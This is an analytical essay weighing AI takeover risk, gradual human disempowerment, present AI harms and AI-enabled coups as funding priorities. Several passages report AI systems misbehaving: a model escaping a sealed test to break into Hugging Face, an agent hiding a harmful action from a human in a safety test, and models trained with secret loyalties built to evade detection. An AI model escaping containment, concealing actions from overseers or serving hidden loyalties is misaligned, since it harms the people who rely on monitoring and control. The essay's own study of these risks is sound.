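- Researchers should focus on AI with open data and open weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, to reduce the dominance of big companies.
- Schools, universities and conferences should learn what AI-text detectors can do and update their policies.
- AI companies should have to watermark what their systems generate.
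- Companies should have to disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people who created it.
- Workers and AI developers should both lobby for policies that protect work, so that large companies don't capture their regulators.

Only some of these would do much for long-term human influence. Better royalties may be fair, but they would not give a novelist more say over the economy or the state. Hazra and colleagues still have good reason to criticise a one-time, non-negotiable $2,500 payment that HarperCollins authors were offered for the use of their books in training. Retraining helps only while people still do some jobs better than AI, and unemployment insurance makes people more dependent on the state. Organising workers addresses influence more directly, because a union can bargain over how an employer uses AI. It has to do so while a strike would still hurt the employer.

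Despite their paper's title, Hazra and colleagues call their position balanced and ask that the future of work receive more attention alongside catastrophic risks. They also doubt that slowing AI down would succeed, because development might move to other countries or companies.

### Signs of erosion so far

Most of the evidence concerns jobs. Hazra and colleagues cite Demirci and colleagues, who found that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work after the release of ChatGPT. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The comparison with manual work makes a general economic slump a less likely explanation. But technology companies were also cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and some clients may have moved the work in-house. The more recent fall in youth employment in South Korea is just as hard to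 interpret.

Labour's share of US income is a broader test, because it covers the whole economy. Several common measures show a decline that began around 2000, two decades before ChatGPT, although Kulveit and colleagues describe the share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. Economists have blamed the decline on offshoring, weaker unions and the rise of very profitable companies that employ few people. A falling share in 2025 and 2026 is therefore what we would expect from gradual disempowerment, but also from a continuation of the older trend.

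Rising wages would also be hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If the model is right, healthy wages today offer little reassurance about the future. Almost any wage data would also be consistent with the theory that human influence is slowly eroding, so other measures are important. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws.

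*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds some evidence about individuals by looking for patterns of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI. It doesn't treat all deference as harmful, but following a chatbot's advice counts as disempowering if, for example, it distorts someone's picture of reality or leaves them with value judgments that aren't really their own. The paper links these cases to gradual disempowerment, which it describes as more permanent and pervasive. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. A translator, for example, would lose work first to another translator who uses AI, and only later to an AI system working alone.

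There is decent evidence that AI already replaces some paid work and can distort some people's judgment. The later steps remain predictions, and none of these studies shows a government neglecting its citizens because its revenue comes from AI.

### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Many critics of gradual disempowerment think that solving alignment would prevent most of it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. Each could have a truthful, superintelligent adviser to warn them well in advance. They would be few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. The critique puts the chance that all humans lose power despite solved alignment at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power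 concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Its author made this rough guess after a couple of days with the paper.

Other critics apply the same reasoning to everyone who owns something. An AI representative could manage a person's savings and vote their shares, protecting their portion of the world's wealth in an economy they don't understand. The owner could hand over every business decision and still collect the profits.

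Defenders of the paper reply that good advice may be useless if acting on it means losing to a competitor. Imagine two rival groups with equally capable, obedient AI. The first group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second group does the same but insists that humans stay in charge. The first group tends to win because it has fewer constraints, and its people have given up control even though their AI did exactly what they asked. An adviser could predict all this and still have no attractive option to offer the second group.

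This example assumes that the loser disappears. If both groups survive, the more careful one may end up with a smaller share of the world's resources. The people in the winning group may also still own whatever their AI earns, and so keep their wealth even though they have given up making decisions. Competition is therefore most likely to override good advice when falling behind is fatal, as it might be in a war, and the argument is less convincing for ordinary business.

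A second reply is that institutions can prevent their own leaders from acting. A chief executive may learn that her company's strategy will make people irrelevant, and follow it anyway because shareholders would replace her if she didn't. Governments have had good scientific advice about climate change for decades and have still acted slowly. An AI adviser can also serve someone other than its users. Suppose citizens need to force a major reform on their government, but the only advanced AI they can use follows government-approved rules against helping to destabilise the state. It might identify the problem and still refuse to help solve it.

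People might not want honest advice. To make the strongest case for the paper it critiques, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products to a public that increasingly prefers flattery. The AI is only partly aligned, since it doesn't seek power but doesn't reliably tell the truth either. Most people choose systems that play down long-term risks, and treat warnings from users of more truthful systems as attacks on their status. The critique describes this version as more convincing than expected, but argues that partial alignment probably wouldn't last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on the problem for years.

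Much of the disagreement is about whether cooperation gets easier as everyone becomes smarter. Two countries with brilliant AI diplomats might quickly agree to end an arms race. Or the weaker country's diplomat might foresee that any deal would leave that country powerless in ten years, and advise against signing. At least one of the paper's authors is openly uncertain whether smarter parties would cooperate more easily.

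The objection is strong against the claim that every human would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who aren't leaders, because leaders who receive a timely warning may use it to protect only themselves. If a small class of owners controlled the economy and the police, and nobody could ever remove them, the loss would resemble a permanent worldwide dictatorship. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, although deliberate power grabs are a danger too. Alignment doesn't determine whom the advisers serve, though it is still essential because nobody could trust them without it.

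### Whether the work can wait

A funder could accept that slow erosion of human influence is a real danger and still leave it for later. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a takeover or a coup may be unstoppable by the time it is obvious, while a slow process gives people time to study it and respond. They would also have much better AI to help them. On this view, today's money should go to the sudden risks.

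The lack of good projects strengthens the case for waiting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their own suggestions include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit companies lose under a rule, the harder they will try to get around it. A country that restricts AI alone may also fall behind countries where people have even less power.

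But waiting works only if people can still respond once the danger is clear. Strikes and tax revolts lose force as employers and governments need people less, so the evidence could become convincing just as people lose the means to act on it. Companies that have grown rich from automation will also fight new rules harder than they would today. This suggests starting with projects that are cheap now and difficult to add later. For example, statistical agencies could begin recording which major decisions companies and ministries leave to AI, since nobody will be able to collect the 2026 figures in 2035.

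### How slow erosion could lead to a takeover

Slow erosion also makes a takeover harder to prevent, most directly because weakened institutions can't stop developers from racing. Suppose two AI companies are equally likely to be first to build superintelligence, and the winner's system has a 20% chance of taking over. An extra month of safety testing would halve that chance, but if only one company does the testing, its chance of being first drops from 50% to 25%.

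If one company tests and the other doesn't, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17.5%. The careful company gives up half its chance of winning to reduce the risk by only 2.5 percentage points. If a regulator makes both companies test, neither falls behind and the risk drops to 10%. The testing method is the same in both cases, so the additional 7.5-point reduction comes entirely from an institution that can enforce the rule. A regulator that the industry has captured, or that can't understand what companies tell it, would lose most of that benefit.

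Gradual automation would also give AI systems much of the access they would need for a takeover. A misaligned system would not have to break into a power grid that a government had already handed over to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate their police, armies and administration because their rivals will. They also warn that officials may need more AI to review decisions too complex for humans. The reviewing systems could miss any flaws they share with the systems they check.

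One critique of this argument, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, grants that competition could make misalignment much harder to handle and push people into relying on misaligned AI. Wealth and formal authority would then offer much less protection, because the owners and officials who hold them would be acting on bad advice.

Some work on institutions therefore affects the risk of takeover as well as society's trajectory. An independent inspectorate with the staff and legal power to delay a dangerous model would reduce the risk of takeover and help people keep control of AI that behaves well. Royalties for musicians, by contrast, would do almost nothing to prevent takeover. A funder worried mainly about takeover has a reason to support some work on slow erosion, especially where it slows the AI race or keeps officials able to check and switch off the systems they use.

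## The case for putting present harms first

Fears of AI takeover and slow disempowerment rest on forecasts. People who would put present harms first argue from damage AI has already done, and most of them distrust those forecasts.

The 2023 Nature editorial is an early statement of this view. In its closing lines, which Price quotes and disputes, the editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. They also wanted governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that the editors had dismissed the extinction worry "without engagement".

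Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made this case more fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

Critics made this case again after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. It contains four arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that there is solid evidence of present harms but only conjecture about extinction. The second is that identifiable people are suffering now. The third is that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the companies responsible, and the fourth is that talk of extinction serves those companies' interests.

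People can want more effort on present harms without rejecting the worry about extinction. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse. He objects only to the share of attention it gets, because he sees "1,000 other things" to worry about. For example, he would like governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Mollick doesn't need to show that a takeover is unlikely, but his argument does assume that attention is scarce, which is a separate dispute.

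### Evidence about an event that has never happened

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, are sincere. He is dismayed that journalists ask them for so little evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had recently hacked into another company's systems. Ball says he could have made up that story himself. He thinks Hubinger had no basis for his 10% figure. By contrast, fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and political deepfakes have victims whom investigators can interview.

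Funders who work on documented harms can also learn from their mistakes, because they can measure their results, whereas nobody can count the takeovers that an alignment grant prevented. For example, a legal clinic can count the workers for whom it has won back pay, and a foundation can move its money if the number is disappointing.

But a lack of precedent is weak evidence that something will never happen. Although there has never been a full-scale nuclear war, military planners have evidence about the risk. They know how many missiles are ready to launch, how few minutes a leader would have to decide, and how often warning systems have raised false alarms.

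People can study takeover in the same way, by breaking it into steps and looking for evidence of each. AI systems would have to be capable enough to outmanoeuvre people. They would also have to act against their developers' intentions and hide it, pursue an aim of their own for a long time, and survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

The evidence about capability has changed the most since the earlier critics wrote. Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" and denied that they could reason. They also dismissed OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, since OpenAI wouldn't let outsiders see the data. A solution that nobody has found can't be in the training data, so the hundreds of results on unsolved mathematical problems that Christiano pointed to in November 2026 are much harder to dismiss.

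Some critics now object to how companies use AI systems' mathematical ability. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, describes a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Ringer complains that companies treat big open problems as benchmarks and rush out results in ways that disempower mathematicians. This complaint would make little sense if the systems couldn't do mathematics.

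There is also some evidence for the next steps. OpenAI's model escaped from a sealed test in July and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent built on Claude hid a harmful action from a human. Neither case shows a system pursuing an aim of its own for months or resisting a serious attempt to stop it. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI's staff could have switched their model off at any time.

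So it is no longer fair to call the early steps conjecture, although the last two still are. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he considers some of Coxon's claims true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise.

Ball is right that nobody can derive a figure of 10% from this evidence. But a funder who spends nothing on takeover is relying on a figure close to zero, which is just as hard to derive.

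Some of the harms on the critics' list are also forecasts. Mollick's claim that "there's going to be an effect of AI on jobs" is a prediction, though a safer one than Hubinger's. Even where jobs have disappeared, as in South Korea, economists can't yet say how many were lost to AI. A funder who accepts only well-documented harms would have to leave out much of what Mollick wants to discuss.

### People who are suffering now

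Hanna and Bender point to software that already discriminates in housing, criminal justice and health care, and to automated management programs that deprive workers of wages they are owed. The gig workers who label data so that chatbots can filter out toxic material do repetitive and often traumatic work. Some employers lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the software's mistakes.

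AI's environmental harms also affect people today. *No need to wait for the future*, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. It argues that focusing on imagined long-term risks does the people affected "a disservice".

The obvious reply is that the victims of a takeover would be just as real. If AI killed everyone in 2035, most of the dead would be people alive today, including the worker with the stolen wages. Donors give more readily to one child with a name and a photograph than to a thousand they can't picture, but that doesn't make the thousand less important.

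Identity matters more when someone owes the victim something. If the police jail a man because software wrongly matched his face to a suspect's, they owe him his freedom and compensation, even if the same money could do more good elsewhere. A company that underpays its workers owes them the unpaid wages. A foundation that harmed none of these people has no such obligation, so this argument is much stronger for governments and AI companies than for foundations.

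Fairness gives a foundation a weaker reason to favour present harms. Hanna and Bender emphasise that these harms fall heavily on poor people and on Black and Indigenous families, while a takeover would threaten everyone. A foundation that gives extra weight to people who are already worse off might count a benefit to them two or three times as much as the same benefit to others. That could decide between two projects that do similar amounts of good, but it would not outweigh a thousandfold difference.

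### Blaming the machine

Ringer argues that companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build" by suggesting that their systems might destroy humanity of their own volition. In Ringer's view, the companies themselves decide to build those systems and to take power away from other people.

The Hugging Face break-in is the critics' main example. Many news reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Ball relates Mitchell's more mundane explanation that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. OpenAI then commissioned an independent report that described AI agents carrying out "workstreams" and "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich observed that the report did not treat the corporations themselves as the investigators in charge, with their own norms and ethics.

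This affects what gets funded. People who think the model caused the break-in will fund research on models, much of which only the companies can do, while people who think the company caused it are more likely to pay for inspectors and lawyers.

But attributing some responsibility to a machine doesn't have to reduce the company's. If a tiger escapes from a zoo because a keeper left the gate open, the zoo is to blame, and much more so than if a rabbit had escaped, because tigers are dangerous.

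Mitchell's account explains how the model was able to leave its test, but not why a model taking a test would break into another company. Investigators need to answer both questions, since a more careful company might someday run a much more capable model with the same tendencies.

Some people who warn of extinction also hold the companies responsible. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Ringer's criticism applies much better to executives who describe their own products as a force of nature than to employees who resign over those products.

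### Who gains from talk of extinction

Critics see several ways the warnings could help AI companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning about a technology's power also advertises it. Bender told the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

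The most serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she hears a coded message in the warnings. The message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

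Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting the people building AI decide how governments will control it. The competition between nations that worried the Nature editors would also help AI companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

A White House event on 29 September 2026 gave the critics some support. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump signed a set of voluntary safety standards with leading technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Trump promised that the country would keep its "very big lead", showing the competitive attitude the Nature editors feared. But he was also praising an "amazing industry", so the hope of profit may have influenced him more than any warning about extinction.

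Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls these stories about corporate motives "clearly false", partly because experts with no stake in the companies share the worry. Surveys of academic researchers show this, as do the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio became an activist the same year. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

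Some people have also risked losing money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also shows that some executives held these fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped competing AI developers would cooperate on safety, much as he urges them to now. The AI researcher David Krueger also told Canadian legislators that the idea of a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products (openparliament.ca).

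All this refutes the claims that AI companies invented the danger and that only people who profit from AI believe in it. It doesn't affect Lennard's argument, because she sets aside what the executives believe and asks whom their words help. A surgeon who sincerely recommends an operation still earns money from it, which is why patients ask for second opinions. Gebru's coded message may even be more persuasive if the executives are sincere, because a person who expects either utopia or apocalypse has a strong reason to want to be in charge. Amodei feared superintelligence in 2013 and now leads one of the companies closest to building it.

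However, some claims about motive fit almost any outcome. Stoller connected the panic to Anthropic's plan to go public at a price that would make many of its employees rich. Soon after Stoller first published his essay, Sam Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public now, and Lennard reports that AI stocks fell that week. Gebru believes the companies were raising the alarm before their share sales and are now using it as an excuse to postpone them. Neither a sale nor a delay is very good evidence that the warnings are a sales tactic if both can be interpreted that way.

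The companies' proposals are more revealing. Voluntary standards cost them little, but binding inspections or full liability for damage could cost them a great deal. When an executive warns of catastrophe and then proposes that the industry police itself, people should be suspicious of the proposal even if they believe the warning. Futrelle (2026) takes roughly this position in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation. He tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

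In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the real problem with the industry's claims is their framing, not the probabilities. He thinks AI companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate, so audiences assume that the people who build a technology know best what it will do to society. That's a good reason to bring labour lawyers and social scientists into the discussion, as the Nature editors wanted. But it doesn't make a takeover any less likely, and a funder still needs to estimate how likely one is.

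### What existing law could do

In her Democracy Now! interview, Gebru said that AI companies market their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Several kinds of law already apply:

- **Liability.** People can sue a company whose carelessness injures them or damages their property. Hugging Face, for instance, could argue that OpenAI was negligent when it turned off safeguards and left its model a route to the internet.
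- **Discrimination.** Under US employment law, a hiring test can be illegal if it screens out far more women than men, even if nobody intended it to, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. As a rule of thumb, regulators look for a pass rate below 80% of the best-performing group's. If software passes 30% of men and 18% of women, the women's rate is only 60% of the men's.
- **Labour.** An employer owes the minimum wage whether a manager or a program records the hours. Workers can therefore claim back pay if software stops the clock whenever they stop typing.
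- **Competition.** Authorities can block mergers and stop a company from using its control of one market, such as cloud computing, to take over another.

These laws are useful only if someone finds out what companies are doing. In remarks published by MIT Sloan, Gebru called for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers, because companies can suppress findings they dislike. A foundation could pay for whistleblowers' lawyers.

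Supporters of this approach think it would also reduce later dangers. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test its systems before releasing them. Lawsuits can force it to hand over internal documents, and competition law can keep a few firms from becoming too powerful to control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* suggests that refocusing on present concerns could help counter long-term existential risks. Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, also think addressing today's problems could help prevent it.

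Liability is a weak deterrent against the biggest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company would pay at most $1 trillion if the disaster happened, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. After a takeover, there might be no court in which to sue. Liability works better against smaller accidents, such as the July break-ins, which could have the same causes as a larger one.

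Competition law can hinder safety. Breaking up a big AI company would reduce its power, but it could leave more companies racing to build superintelligence. If several companies agreed to slow down together, as Amodei has urged, a court might treat the agreement as illegal collusion.

All of this also depends on enforcement. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, shares the critics' impatience with talk of doomsday, but says that America's public-interest regulators "no longer function". If he is right, existing law will protect few people until someone rebuilds the agencies that enforce it. Meanwhile, foundations can pay for private lawsuits, but these mostly begin after the harm has happened, and private lawyers cannot inspect a model in the laboratory before its release.

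## The case for spreading effort across many risks

A foundation director might think an AI takeover is possible, worry that people will slowly lose influence, and want a worker cheated by software to get his wages back. Some people with views like hers deliberately divide their effort, for two main reasons. AI may cause many serious problems at about the same time, and nobody knows the probabilities well enough to justify working on only one danger.

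### A century of problems in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect the problems to arrive together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they reject the "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and people permanently lose power, or it succeeds and AI solves every other problem.

Their argument starts with the pace of research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human thinking. They expect a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten once AI does much of the world's research.

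They ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology speeds up, but people don't think any faster and parliaments don't meet more often.

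MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics, where reasoning alone can achieve a lot, and slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments are expensive or slow. The hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano pointed to in November 2026 fit that prediction, but they don't show that progress in the slower fields will also speed up.

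AI takeover is one of ten headings on their list of "grand challenges". They still consider it more neglected than it should be. The other nine are:

- **Highly destructive technologies.** Engineered pathogens are one example. Another is a drone swarm with one insect-sized weapon for every person on Earth, which would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.
- **Concentration of power.** This includes coups carried out with obedient AI.
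- **Value lock-in.** A regime could make its values permanent by staffing itself with copies of one loyal AI model.
- **AI agents and digital minds.** Courts will have to decide who pays for the harm an agent does, and society may have to decide whether AI systems can themselves suffer harm.
- **Space governance.** The first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth could outgrow all the others.
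- **Competitive pressures.** Fast growth may reward whoever takes the most risks.
- **Epistemic disruption.** Cheap, expert persuasion could damage people's ability to reason together.
- **Abundance.** Enormous new wealth might reach only a few people.
- **Unknown unknowns.** Nobody in 1925 could have listed most of the problems of the next hundred years.

A long list of risks doesn't by itself justify spreading effort evenly across them. MacAskill and Moorhouse count something as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and an ideal civilisation. If takeover has a 10% chance of destroying nearly all of that value, it could matter a hundred times as much as a problem that barely meets the threshold.

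The better argument for spreading effort is that the problems affect one another. Merging the leading AI companies into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give a few people enormous power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power by force, but could rule out some alignment techniques. Even if takeover is by far the largest risk, someone who studies only takeover could easily make another problem worse without noticing.

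### What can wait for better AI

The obvious objection is that aligned superintelligence could deal with the other nine. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some kinds of work. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology, and technologies for reshaping people's preferences, until later. But they think people should start now in any of these cases:

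- The problem will arrive before there is AI that can solve it.
- The opportunity to act will close before then.
- Work now would change how soon people get superintelligent help, who gets it, or what kind of advice it gives.

Opportunities can close early because the first rules tend to stick. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027. Human schedules, such as presidential terms, also matter because greater machine intelligence won't shorten the term of a reckless president elected just before the transformation.

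Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both might sign an agreement to share. Once one country has superintelligence, it has little reason to sign. Such a deal depends on both governments believing they might lose, and in September President Trump promised that America would keep its "very big lead".

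The test is a useful reply to Dickens's argument that research on these problems will come too late or prove unnecessary, but it is rather easy to pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that eight of their ten headings could qualify. The test would be more useful to funders if they applied it to individual projects. For example, "space governance" is too broad to call urgent, but drafting a clause for a treaty that diplomats will negotiate next year is clearly urgent.

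MacAskill and Moorhouse particularly like projects that would help with many problems at once. They want civil servants to have access to the best AI models, and suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also hope for AI tools that improve public reasoning. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. That is encouraging, but a government could build a similar chatbot to spread false beliefs.

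### Coups with obedient AI

A coup is the clearest example of a problem that alignment could leave unsolved. Traditionally, a coup needs many willing people. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of a longer report, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their consent.

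In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) discuss AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects are most likely to attempt a coup with it, even in established democracies. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to the person in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if an AI system is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, its designers have to decide how confident it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Alignment researchers can try to make the system follow whatever rule the designers pick, but a system that always obeys the president is aligned in that sense too.

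AI could also have secret loyalties. An engineer or executive might train a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone, planning for the army to buy it. Alignment research would help, because methods for finding a goal that a model acquired by accident might also find one that somebody planted. But the person who planted it will know about those methods and try to defeat them.

The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems. A company's leaders could use an unreleased model to plan a coup while everyone else's models are too weak to help stop it. Better alignment wouldn't prevent this, but a law might, if it made companies disclose their strongest models and share access to them with several branches of government.

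Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) about the report. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Building a private army takes factories that outsiders might notice. The elected leader needs much less new equipment, and each step could look like ordinary politics.

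This case is also a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a coup, but it requires fewer new developments than an AI takeover does. The AI doesn't need aims of its own, and people have been seizing power from one another for thousands of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of a human power grab to come earlier than that of AI takeover, because AI can more easily seize power on behalf of people who already have some.

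A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI with the weapons, and they couldn't easily use other people to monitor it. If the AI had hidden aims, it could keep the power for itself. Work that makes coups harder should therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover too, so even a funder who cares only about takeover has some reason to pay for it.

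### Dividing money between worldviews

Other people spread their effort because they don't trust anyone's estimates enough to concentrate it on one risk. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation he co-founded, supported several very different causes. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, values or how to reason under uncertainty.

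His main example concerns chickens. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages could produce the equivalent of an extra year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all. No experiment can settle how much hens matter, and under almost any answer, one cause is clearly better than the other.

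Karnofsky argues that a funder shouldn't put all its money behind the worldview that looks best, because returns diminish. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that, past a certain point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide among ten worldviews. A $10 million grant does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Giving all $100 million to the best one only doubles its 5 units to 10. Giving $10 million to each does 5 + 9 = 14 units, so spreading the money does more good even though a $10 million grant does five times as much under the best worldview as under each of the others. Giving the best worldview somewhat more than an equal share would probably do better still.

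The result reverses when the best worldview is more than nine times as good. At twenty times, concentrating does 40 units of good and spreading does 29. Many people who worry about extinction think their cause is thousands of times as good as others because of the future generations at stake. Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails when the differences are that large, but he doubts the calculations that produce them and tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in value.

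He also argues from fairness. People with different values, not yet knowing which of them will become rich, might agree that whoever does will give something to everyone's favourite cause. Under the same rule about diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause loses at most half the good it could have had, and the other causes gain a great deal. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Karnofsky developed this into a system that divides money into "buckets" for different worldviews. Each bucket's size would depend on factors such as how credible the worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what a fair agreement would give it.

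The foundation has since changed its emphasis. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* treats moral disagreement as the most compelling reason to spread money, because some values may have no common scale. Someone who thinks human suffering is bad in a distinctive way can't say how many years of hen suffering would be equally bad. The foundation admits that this position is controversial in philosophy.

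That reason is of limited use for dividing money among AI risks. Coefficient Giving's four worldviews are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Takeovers and coups both belong under catastrophic risk. Whether a takeover has a 1% or a 50% chance of happening is a question of fact, so the lack of a common moral scale doesn't affect it. The lack of a common scale matters more when a funder compares a small reduction in extinction risk with freeing an innocent man police jailed because of faulty software.

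### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar cases and no precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

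Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. The asteroid YR4 was also a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research that could settle disagreements, including work by researchers from opposing camps and studies of how criminals actually use AI.

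They don't think governments can simply compromise in the meantime, because protection against one danger can increase another. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI makes them easier for officials to monitor, which would help against an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those companies. Releasing models for anyone to download has the opposite effects.

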